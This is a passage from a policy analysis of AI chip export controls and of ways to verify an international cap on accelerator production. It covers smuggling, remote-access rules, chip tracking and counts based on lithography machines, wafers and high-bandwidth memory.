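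Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had arrived in 2024, with 140,000 as their central figure. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement was getting better or worse.

Later reports about one company suggest the amounts could be large. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. At $26,000 for an H100, $12 billion would buy about 460,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because buyers also pay for servers and newer chips cost more, and there is no public estimate of the share that went to China. The Commerce Department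 added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The company says it conducted "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

Smuggled chips, like Huawei's dies from TSMC, would appear in a count at the plant. They are much more likely to be missing from a count of chips in use, because their buyers can't safely declare them. If governments later wanted to register the world's existing chips, an amnesty for smuggled ones might help more than extra inspectors, but the US government would find it hard to offer one while still prosecuting smugglers.

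### Rented computing power and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips it could not buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That view was reasonable when the rules were meant to keep hardware out of certain countries, but it made less sense once they were meant to limit who could train AI models.

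The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, closed most of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau reviews applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which it considers less of a threat.

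"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres linked to share work count as one, and that the rule also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers after the export. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

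The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule makes it harder for chip designers with Chinese parent companies to overcome the foundry presumption, and it formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The new rule came 18 months after the administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

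Even this broad rule depends only on who the customer is. An operator in Malaysia with a licence for 50,000 chips could apply for 50,000 more, and if it rented all of them to European companies, the new control on remote access would not cover those rentals. BIS will learn a great deal about who uses foreign data centres, but it will not get a total count of the chips in them.

### The Chip Security Act

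All these rules depend on knowing where chips are after the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they had been diverted. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could choose the method, such as periodic inspections or chips that answer an electronic "ping".

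A ping works because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply takes *t* seconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. However, a chip in a warehouse has no power and doesn't answer.

The alternative is the "periodic" inspections the bill calls for. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring the chips back in time.

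The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately told him that Nvidia could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

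The bill is not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that this was the last approval needed. Another of the three bills would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200, for at least 18 months. By 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final text.

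A working location check would help a future treaty, and *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests using export controls to test methods for international agreements. But as drafted, the bill covers only chips sent abroad, so China would learn nothing about the much larger number of chips in the United States.

### How much Huawei makes

McGuire compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's, using the companies' published plans and two sets of assumptions about Huawei. The median case follows the highest public estimates of Huawei's output, and the high case doubles them.

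| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027. In the high case, Huawei makes 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia in 2027 but supplies only 2 percent as much computing power, because its chips improve so little. According to Huawei's own plans, its main chips for 2026 will perform worse than the 910C. McGuire thinks SMIC may be struggling to make good dies and TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in Huawei's recent accelerators.

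Memory is another constraint. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which McGuire cites, thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory.

These forecasts are a year old and leave out China's other chip designers, and McGuire supports the controls. But the gap is so wide that Huawei would have to make several times as many chips as in the high case to change the conclusion for 2026.

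### Does denial put production out of inspectors' reach?

Critics of denial argue that a country that can't buy chips builds its own supply chain. Its chips are then made outside the foreign plants where other governments could count or limit production. The country also depends less on foreigners, so it has less reason to let their inspectors in. If all of this is right, each year of denial makes a verified cap harder to achieve.

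China's behaviour only partly supports the first step. Beijing was subsidising chip plants years before 2022, as Khan's figures show, so denial did not start the effort. Relaxing denial hasn't stopped it either. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by early 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, but the Chinese government held up most of the imports. McGuire interpreted an earlier refusal of Nvidia's weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic. That explanation has become less convincing, since Beijing held up imports even after it gained access to the better chip.

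Denial probably speeds up China's effort to make its own chips, because it gives Huawei customers who would rather buy from Nvidia. It also slows that effort by withholding chipmaking equipment. McGuire argues that equipment controls have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre level, which TSMC had reached by 2018. On the evidence so far, the slowing effect has been stronger.

The evidence is stronger for the next step, that production moves away from foreign enforcement points. TSMC openly made Huawei's first Ascend accelerators until American rules stopped it in 2020. Inspectors could have counted those dies at the same plants as Nvidia's. McGuire notes that the controls now force Chinese companies to make all their advanced AI chips in China.

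So far the uncertainty is small. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, a difference of 600,000. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, so the uncertainty is about 360,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3.6 percent of a world limit of 10 million, and less than the 658,000 that a cheat could hide from inspectors whose estimates have a standard error of 2 percent. Governments that wanted only a loose cap could almost ignore this uncertainty.

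They could not ignore it if Chinese production took off. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies can use, including chips that they rent:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
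| More sales and rental | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Two cases give the same ratio of 5 between American and Chinese computing power, but they would be very different for an inspector. If the United States has 100 units of computing power in 2030, Chinese companies would have 20 under either a looser policy with weak domestic production or strict enforcement with strong domestic production. Under strict enforcement with weak domestic production, they would have only about 6.

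Under the looser policy, at least 14 of the 20 units come from the extra sales and rental, so they are made in foreign plants. Under strict enforcement, at least 14 come from the extra production in China, where foreign inspectors would need Beijing's permission. This assumes that the American total, and what Rhodium Group means by weak and strong, are the same under both policies. If strict enforcement itself made Chinese production strong, the United States would be no further ahead in 2030 than under the looser policy, and counting the chips would be much harder.

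That condition is doubtful. Rhodium Group considers it uncertain how strong Chinese production will be under either policy, and there has been little sign since 2022 that tighter controls raise it by that much. The danger to a future cap is real, but mostly after 2027.

The last step, that China would have less reason to admit inspectors, is the hardest to test because nobody has asked to inspect SMIC. The argument is plausible, since a country that depends on foreign chips has more to lose by refusing inspection. Denial also gives China a reason to hide SMIC's dependence on foreign machines. But a country with no plants would have nothing to offer in exchange for access to TSMC's plants. China might be more willing to accept mutual inspection with a modest chip industry than with none, if Washington agreed not to base new controls on what the inspectors saw.

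### Denial as leverage for an agreement

Some supporters of a mutual slowdown want more denial, or at least a credible threat of it. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

The threat can work only if China prefers the agreement to a race under tighter controls. If China also preferred the agreement to a race under the present controls, it would sign without a threat. China must also believe that Washington will not tighten the controls if China signs. Otherwise, China would expect to accept limits on its own AI and lose the foreign chips anyway.

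The two governments have made a bargain of this kind before, though not about AI. In the truce of November 2025, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China suspended new controls on rare earths. By contrast, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had got little in return for allowing H200 sales to China. In September 2026 American officials were not offering to negotiate over chip controls, so China could not get them removed by agreeing to a limit.

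Rhodium Group describes a related argument, which it associates with Anthropic and many advocates of tough controls, that the United States can slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. Denial would then give the United States a lead, and with it time for caution, even without an agreement. But a government could easily use the same lead to go faster, and President Trump has been clear that he wants to stay ahead.

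Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the controls give the United States much leverage. The British institute argues that smuggling undermines them, that better algorithms let Chinese developers do more with fewer chips, and that American policy keeps changing. Its main example is DeepSeek, which produced a competitive model cheaply. That example is weaker than it looks, because Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, as McGuire points out. The argument about changing policy is stronger, because a government that expects the controls to loosen again next year has little reason to make concessions now to have them removed.

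Rhodium Group thinks any coherent policy has to begin with stopping smuggling and unregulated rental. That applies to bargaining as well, since China won't make concessions for chips it can already get. In the looser of its two scenarios, Chinese companies would rent computing power from large American cloud companies. This might suit a bargain better than sales do, because an American operator can cut off a customer in a day but can't recall a chip it has sold. The rented chips would also stay in data centres, and Washington could require the owners to report them, though Beijing would see both of these controls as reasons to refuse.

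Rhodium Group expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably produce something between the two scenarios, while Beijing keeps building its own industry. That would weaken American leverage, which depends on timing. Under strict enforcement, the American lead would be about twelvefold in 2027 but could shrink to fivefold by 2030 if Chinese production grew strongly. China would have the most to gain from a deal around 2027, although Washington might then feel the least need for one. Inspectors would also have fewer Chinese plants to check than under a later deal.

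## Why control of lithography machines suits denial but not verified caps

China has few advanced chip plants partly because it can't buy the best machines for them. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped it an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, and McGuire credits equipment controls with holding SMIC at the 7-nanometre level. Control of one company's machines can therefore do a lot to limit what a large country makes. But it would be a very poor way to cap what everyone makes, mainly because it's so hard to infer the number of accelerators from the number of machines.

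### Why EUV machines are easy to withhold

An EUV machine costs around $200 million, weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in dozens of freight containers. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, nearly all to five chipmakers: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. A smuggler who got one across a border would still need ASML's engineers to assemble it, which takes months.

The owner of an EUV machine also depends on ASML to keep it running. To make the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The tin slowly dirties the mirror that gathers the light, so the machine needs frequent maintenance. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that EUV machines would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. It also reported that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Nvidia has no such control over an H100, which a smuggler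 can carry in a suitcase and run for years without the company's help.

Just as important, China had no EUV machines when the refusals began, so denial only had to keep the number at zero. SMIC had ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it.

### The dispute over older machines

Denial is harder with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, because China already owns many. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Netherlands began to restrict exports of some of them in 2023. Chinese companies stocked up while they could, and in the first half of 2024 China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales.

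The MATCH Act, an American bill, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do, and it would also affect Japanese suppliers such as Tokyo Electron.

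In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) described a ban on servicing and reported that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. By December, as Faisal reported, negotiators had replaced the ban with a requirement for American permission. The MATCH Act is one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to add to the annual defence bill. In *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 葉 (2026) expected a final vote before the year-end recess and cited a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

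The Dutch government objects to a foreign law that would control a Dutch company's exports. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Reuters, reports that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures.

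ASML objects that the Act would speed up China's development of rival machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China, so it has a financial interest in this argument. The company could still be right, and the evidence on Chinese machines gives some idea of how soon China could produce rivals.

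### What China can make without ASML's best machines

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the light in an immersion machine. A plant without EUV can still print very fine patterns by splitting a dense layer into several coarser patterns and printing them one after another. This takes more steps, and each pattern has to line up almost perfectly with the last, so costs rise and more dies fail.

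SMIC has used this method to reach the 7-nanometre level. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a processor that SMIC had made this way. In late 2025 TechInsights found a chip made with a denser SMIC process in a newer Huawei phone, though that process was still less dense than the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020. SMIC also makes dies for Huawei's AI accelerators, though perhaps not for most of the recent ones.

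Chipmakers can make good accelerators without EUV. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading accelerator of 2020, on a 7-nanometre process that didn't use it. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A country with enough immersion machines, memory and electricity could build a large AI data centre from chips like the A100, at a higher cost.

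China's next problem is making its own immersion machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had delivered its first five, which a chip plant was testing at the 28-nanometre level. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares that rate of five machines a year with ASML's 130. Chinese toolmakers are doing much better in etching and depositing materials.

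Huawei helps fund Chinese lithography suppliers and pushes their tools into SMIC's plants, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. The most prominent of these tools uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML. This shows how much China still depends on foreign parts, but also how denial could fail, since a government that can trace every complete machine may still lose track of the lenses.

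Chinese EUV machines are further away. In October the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. The company promises a commercial version in three to five years, but Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

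Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the light source produces 15 watts. The industry has long treated about 250 watts as the minimum for mass production. At 15 watts, a machine would need roughly 17 times as long to deliver the same dose of light to a wafer. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. China has a prototype of a complete machine, but James noted that it had made no chips by August.

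Dassen is probably right that restrictions encourage Chinese toolmakers, but they could still hold China back for most of a decade, which would be a good result for a policy of denial.

### Why a count of machines is not a count of accelerators

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap world production at 10 million accelerators a year and propose to enforce the cap through ASML. The case against this plan has three premises, some more important than others.

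Lithography machines last for years. ASML has said that about 95 percent of the systems it sold over the past three decades are still in use. If it stopped selling EUV machines today, TSMC could still print at least as many wafers next year as it did this year. Stopping sales was enough to deny EUV to China because China had no machines, but a cap would also have to cover the few hundred that other countries already run.

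The second premise is that the same machines print many kinds of chip. EUV plants make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and memory makers use EUV too. A foundry can switch from phone processors to AI dies on the same process by loading a different set of masks. The machine itself doesn't change, so an inspector who counted the machines again would not detect the switch.

Third, some accelerators don't need EUV, so a count based on EUV machines would leave out Huawei's SMIC-made chips. That error is small while Huawei supplies so little computing power, but it would grow if a cap pushed more Chinese buyers towards Huawei.

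Of these, the second does the most damage today. A short calculation shows how much:

*A* = *M* × *r* × *h* ÷ *e* × *s* × *g* ÷ *d*.

*A* is the number of accelerators made a year and *M* is the number of machines. The other terms have the values below. Chipmakers keep most of these figures secret, so several are assumed round numbers.

| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, *M* | 100 | Example |
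| Exposures per hour, *r* | 100 | Assumed; ASML advertises up to 220 for one recent model |
| Hours in use per year, *h* | 5,600 | Assumed; about 64% of the year |
| EUV exposures per wafer, *e* | 14 | Assumed; a rough figure for TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which includes the H100's process |
| Good dies per wafer, *g* | 48 | About 60 H100 dies, with an assumed yield of 80% |
| Dies per accelerator, *d* | 1 | H100 |

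A hundred machines make 56 million exposures a year, enough for 4 million wafers. The remaining term, *s*, is the share of those wafers that carry accelerator dies:

| Share of wafers, *s* | Wafers for accelerators | H100s per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200,000 | 9.6 million |
| 10% | 400,000 | 19.2 million |
| 25% | 1,000,000 | 48 million |
| 50% | 2,000,000 | 96 million |

The machines are the same in every row, yet the last row has ten times as many accelerators as the first. Different assumptions about speed or yield would change all four totals by the same proportion, so the last would still be ten times the first. If the plants made B200s, which need two dies each, the totals would range from roughly 5 million to 50 million.

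Nobody could finish 96 million H100s next year, because memory and packaging would run out long before that. That limit on production is a reason to look at memory and packaging.

To match a mediocre count of chips, inspectors estimating from machines would need to know the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point, even if every other term were exact. Such a count, with a 2 percent standard error, can reliably detect an extra 658,000 H100s. Making those chips would take about 13,700 wafers, a third of one percent of the 4 million.

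Even if inspectors knew the exact number of machines, the other terms would be uncertain. If their estimates of speed, hours, exposures per wafer, share and good dies each had an independent error of 5 percent, the combined error would be about 11 percent (5% × √5). Against a declared total of 10 million chips, the test would then reliably detect only an excess of about 3.7 million or more.

### Limiting the number of machines

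Although these objections hold for any one year, a limit on machine sales does bound production in the long run. A plant can't make more EUV chips than its machines can print, and a country with no new machines can't expand production indefinitely.

The bound is very loose. On the same assumptions, one machine printing only H100 dies could print enough for 1.92 million H100s a year, so five or six machines could supply the whole 10 million. To enforce the cap by limiting the number of machines, governments would have to shut down almost all the world's EUV capacity, which would also stop production of most new phones and computers.

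A freeze on sales of lithography machines would take years to have much effect. If machines last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, a complete stop would take ten years to halve the number in use, and ASML sells upgrades that make existing machines faster. Meanwhile, foundries could move wafers from phones to accelerators. Raising accelerators' share of wafers from 5 to 50 percent would produce ten times as many, enough to sustain the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power for about two and a half years even if chips stopped improving. AI companies can usually outbid phone makers for wafers, so phone buyers would probably face shortages first.

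A limit on EUV machines would be the easiest to check. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, each of which is enormous and has its own serial number. Chinese officials could compare ASML's delivery records with Dutch customs data and visit the handful of companies that receive the machines. Accounting for a few hundred thousand chips would be much harder. A verified cap on EUV machines therefore looks quite practical, but it would barely limit the number of accelerators.

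Beijing would also have reason to refuse a freeze, which would leave China with no EUV machines while its rivals have hundreds. If China were instead allowed to buy some, Washington would have to give up its most effective form of denial for a limit that did little.

Machine controls make more sense alongside a cap that inspectors enforce by other means. Like the MIRI draft, the regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe would protect its cap by normally denying chipmaking equipment to outsiders, who then couldn't easily build plants beyond the inspectors' reach. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking the equipment as well as the chips would help if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips, because smaller plants would then be enough to break the rules. Barnett and colleagues also list restrictions on equipment separately from inspections that check a maximum number of chips.

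### Reading the machines' records

Another reply is that inspectors with access to the machines' logs could count exposures instead of estimating them from assumed speed and hours. A modern lithography machine logs each wafer it exposes, when it did so and which mask it used.

The total number of exposures alone wouldn't help much in verifying a cap. Making 658,000 extra H100s would take 13,700 wafers and about 192,000 exposures out of 56 million. Plants sometimes strip a wafer and reprint a layer after a mistake, and a small change in how often they did this could hide that many exposures.

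Logs become far more useful if inspectors also know what is on each mask. They could then count only the exposures for accelerator dies, leaving out phone chips, which would remove the tenfold uncertainty. They would have to examine the masks themselves because they can't identify the product from the size of an exposure. An H100 die nearly fills the largest area that a machine can print at once, but a phone maker fills the same area with several small dies.

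Even perfect logs would give only a count of wafers, so yield would still be uncertain. Inspectors would also need similar records from the DUV machines at SMIC, and someone would have to persuade Beijing to release them.

Trust is the bigger problem. The records belong to the plant, which could alter them, or to ASML, whose government is an American ally. A Chinese official shown a file from TSMC's machines would want proof that it was complete, and probably access to the machines. The logs and masks would also expose customers' designs and some of TSMC's most valuable methods. Governments could perhaps start collecting logs within months, since the machines already produce them, but agreeing on how to prove that the logs are complete and unaltered would take longer.

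If foreign inspectors were allowed to examine masks and machine logs inside TSMC, they could presumably also count finished dies as they leave the plant. That would give them a better figure and reveal fewer of TSMC's secrets. The logs would still be useful as a second source. If a plant declared 4 million wafers but its logs recorded enough exposures for 5 million, it would have to explain the difference.

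### Cutting off parts and service

Governments could use their control of EUV machines to reduce chip output quickly only by withholding parts or shutting the machines down remotely. If Bloomberg's report is right about how much maintenance the machines need, many would fail within months of losing ASML's support. A remote shutdown would be faster still.

Control of lithography machines works well as an emergency stop but badly as a cap. Suppose ASML withdrew support from 80 of the 100 machines. The other 20 could still process 800,000 wafers a year, and the foundry could make the same 9.6 million H100s with a quarter of those wafers. It would have good reason to, because accelerators earn so much. Up to a point, the cuts would fall almost entirely on other chips.

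Rival governments could verify some of this. Barnett and colleagues suggest satellite and electricity checks for closed plants, but these would not show whether one machine inside a working plant was idle, so an inspector would have to visit. Chinese officials could watch ASML's shipments of spare parts, but the plants might already have stockpiled them.

A threat to have ASML switch off EUV machines would affect only plants in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other friendly countries, because China has no EUV machines. Beijing could not carry out the threat itself, and it might doubt that the Dutch government would cripple TSMC if American companies received too many chips.

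SMIC depends on ASML's DUV machines, and the servicing terms of the MATCH Act target that dependence. A strict policy could slow SMIC before its existing machines wear out, which would make denial of DUV machines more like denial of EUV machines. It is harder to predict how fast output would fall, because SMIC could take parts from spare machines, train its own engineers or turn to other repair companies, and it has had years of warning.

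A Chinese government negotiating a mutual cap would notice that the United States and its allies could slow SMIC's plants, while it could do nothing similar to TSMC's. It might ask for guaranteed servicing of its lithography machines as part of the agreement. Offering this could be useful to Washington, which could withdraw the guarantee if China broke the cap, but inspectors would still have to count the chips to know whether China had broken it.

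### Design software and materials

Most of this argument extends to chip design software. Chip designers depend heavily on a few American suppliers, so denial is possible, at least for new versions, although software is easier to copy and smuggle than a 180-tonne lithography machine. The United States tried denial in May 2025, when it told the leading suppliers to stop selling to Chinese customers without a licence. It lifted the restrictions in July as part of a trade deal. Khan had recommended controls on the software that plants need, but treated controls on chip designers as a backup.

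Design software is even less useful than lithography machines for verifying a cap. Once a designer has finished a layout, a foundry can make a thousand dies from it or ten million without using the software again, so counting licences would not show how many chips were made. Photomasks have a similar drawback, since one set can print a great many wafers.

Materials such as photoresist are better in one respect, because plants use them up. A plant that can't get more has to stop when its stock runs out, however many machines it owns. Japanese companies dominate the supply of advanced photoresists, which makes denial feasible. But when Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, Korean chipmakers kept their plants running, partly by buying photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium.

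A limit on photoresist would reduce the total number of wafers much sooner than a limit on machine sales. But like a limit on machines, it wouldn't separate AI chips from phone chips made with the same process, because both use the same materials. A plant with enough photoresist for 4 million wafers could still choose to make accelerators on 200,000 of them or on 2 million. To cap accelerators this way, a government would have to ration every advanced chip, or follow the wafers to a stage where AI chips begin to look different from the rest.

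## What chip, memory, packaging and server plants can do

AI chips first look different from other advanced chips at the foundry, because the logic die of most accelerators has wide connections along its edges for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Phone processors don't have these connections.

The die then goes through packaging and server assembly before anyone can use it. Treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, suggest monitoring all these stages. That would be thorough, but governments may get access to only one or two. The stages differ a lot in what else the plants make, which government has power over them, and whether the company knows where its products end up.

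### Logic dies

A foundry can count the wafers that enter and leave its lines and the dies that pass testing. It also knows which product is on each wafer, because it loads the masks and bills the customer. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below, so its records would cover most AI dies.

They would mostly concern products other than AI chips, though. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the four largest American designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four combined.

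Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's foundries made about 3.8 million advanced wafers that year. If they had moved 1% of those wafers, or 38,000, from phones to AI, they could have made 1.8 million more H100s, at 48 good dies per wafer.

Outsiders would struggle to notice such a shift. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price, and its quarterly figures for 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its own estimates of AI's share also vary, and elsewhere it gives about 12%. Two percentage points of 3.8 million wafers would be enough for 3.7 million H100s.

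Inspectors who could read the foundry's product records would avoid this problem, but they would still have to convert dies into accelerators. An H100 has one logic die and a B200 has two. AMD's MI300X has eight, stacked on four other dies that handle connections, for a total of 12. Ten million dies could therefore make 10 million H100s, 5 million B200s or about 830,000 MI300Xs. Inspectors could learn almost nothing from a single total for all dies, so they would need a separate count for each product.

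A government with authority over TSMC could cap AI dies in the same way, product by product. A cap on all advanced wafers would have the same weakness as a limit on lithography machines, because the foundry could make more AI dies by making fewer phone chips.

A foundry usually sells to the chip's designer, not its user. TSMC sells dies to Nvidia, Nvidia sells accelerators to server makers and distributors, and they sell servers to cloud companies, which may rent them to somebody else. Broadcom arranges production of many of Google's accelerators, which adds another step. TSMC can therefore know its customer well without knowing who will use the chip. It may not even know who designed the chip, as when a front company got it to make dies for Huawei.

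So a foundry can help deny production to a rival's chip designers if it checks who its customers are. It is much less useful for keeping Nvidia's chips from a Chinese cloud company, because Nvidia places the order whoever the final buyer is.

### Converting memory into accelerators

HBM is a much better indicator of AI chip production than wafers are. Epoch AI estimates that the same four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024, and that their share reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes HBM and advanced packaging as products made almost exclusively for AI.

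The natural thing to count is the finished stack, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of them. If they supply *M* stacks, each accelerator needs *m*, and a fraction *y* of accelerators survive packaging, the number of accelerators is

*A* = *M* × *y* ÷ *m*.

The conversion factor depends on the model. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's 910B, and ignores losses in packaging.

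| Accelerator | Stacks | Gigabytes | Number from 50 million stacks | Number from 1 billion gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B | 4 | 64 | 12.5 million | 15.6 million |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 80 | 10 million | 12.5 million |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 141 | 8.3 million | 7.1 million |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 192 | 6.3 million | 5.2 million |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 288 | 6.3 million | 3.5 million |

The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but the same number of stacks, because each stack holds 36 gigabytes instead of 24. An inspector would therefore need to account for the change of model only when counting gigabytes rather than stacks.

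If inspectors knew that Nvidia had received a billion gigabytes of memory and assumed it made only B200s, they would estimate 5.2 million accelerators. But by late 2025, B300s, which have more memory, made up 63% of Nvidia's unit sales. If the rest were B200s, the average accelerator would have 252 gigabytes and the true number would be just under 4 million, so the inspectors' estimate would be more than 1.2 million too high.

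A cheat could exploit the same uncertainty in the other direction by declaring B300s and making B200s, which would hide 1.7 million accelerators. Inspectors could probably detect this from the memory makers' records if they counted stacks by type, as they should, because a billion gigabytes is about 28 million of the B300's larger stacks or 42 million of the B200's 24-gigabyte ones. They still couldn't be sure how many accelerators were made, because the H200 also uses 24-gigabyte stacks but only six of them. The 42 million stacks could go into about 5 million B200s or 7 million H200s.

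New chip models also change how strict a cap on memory is. A cap on the number of accelerators loosens as chips get faster, but a cap on gigabytes tightens if designers give each accelerator more memory. Under a cap of a billion gigabytes, replacing B200s with B300s would reduce the number of accelerators by a third. Total 16-bit speed would fall by about as much, because the two chips are roughly equally fast. Nvidia would have a strong reason to go back to the B200, or to design a chip that needs even less memory.

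South Korea's government has authority over SK Hynix and Samsung, and the US government over Micron, though Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. A memory cap would therefore need at least two governments and preferably all four. Memory makers know their few HBM customers well, but these are chip designers and packaging companies, so a memory maker, like a foundry, seldom knows who will use the accelerator.

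### The American controls on memory

The United States began to deny HBM to China in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that advanced AI models need HBM's memory capacity and speed. Two of the three suppliers are Korean, so American law had to reach Korean factories for this to work. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls* (2024) describes how the rule extended American authority to more goods made abroad.

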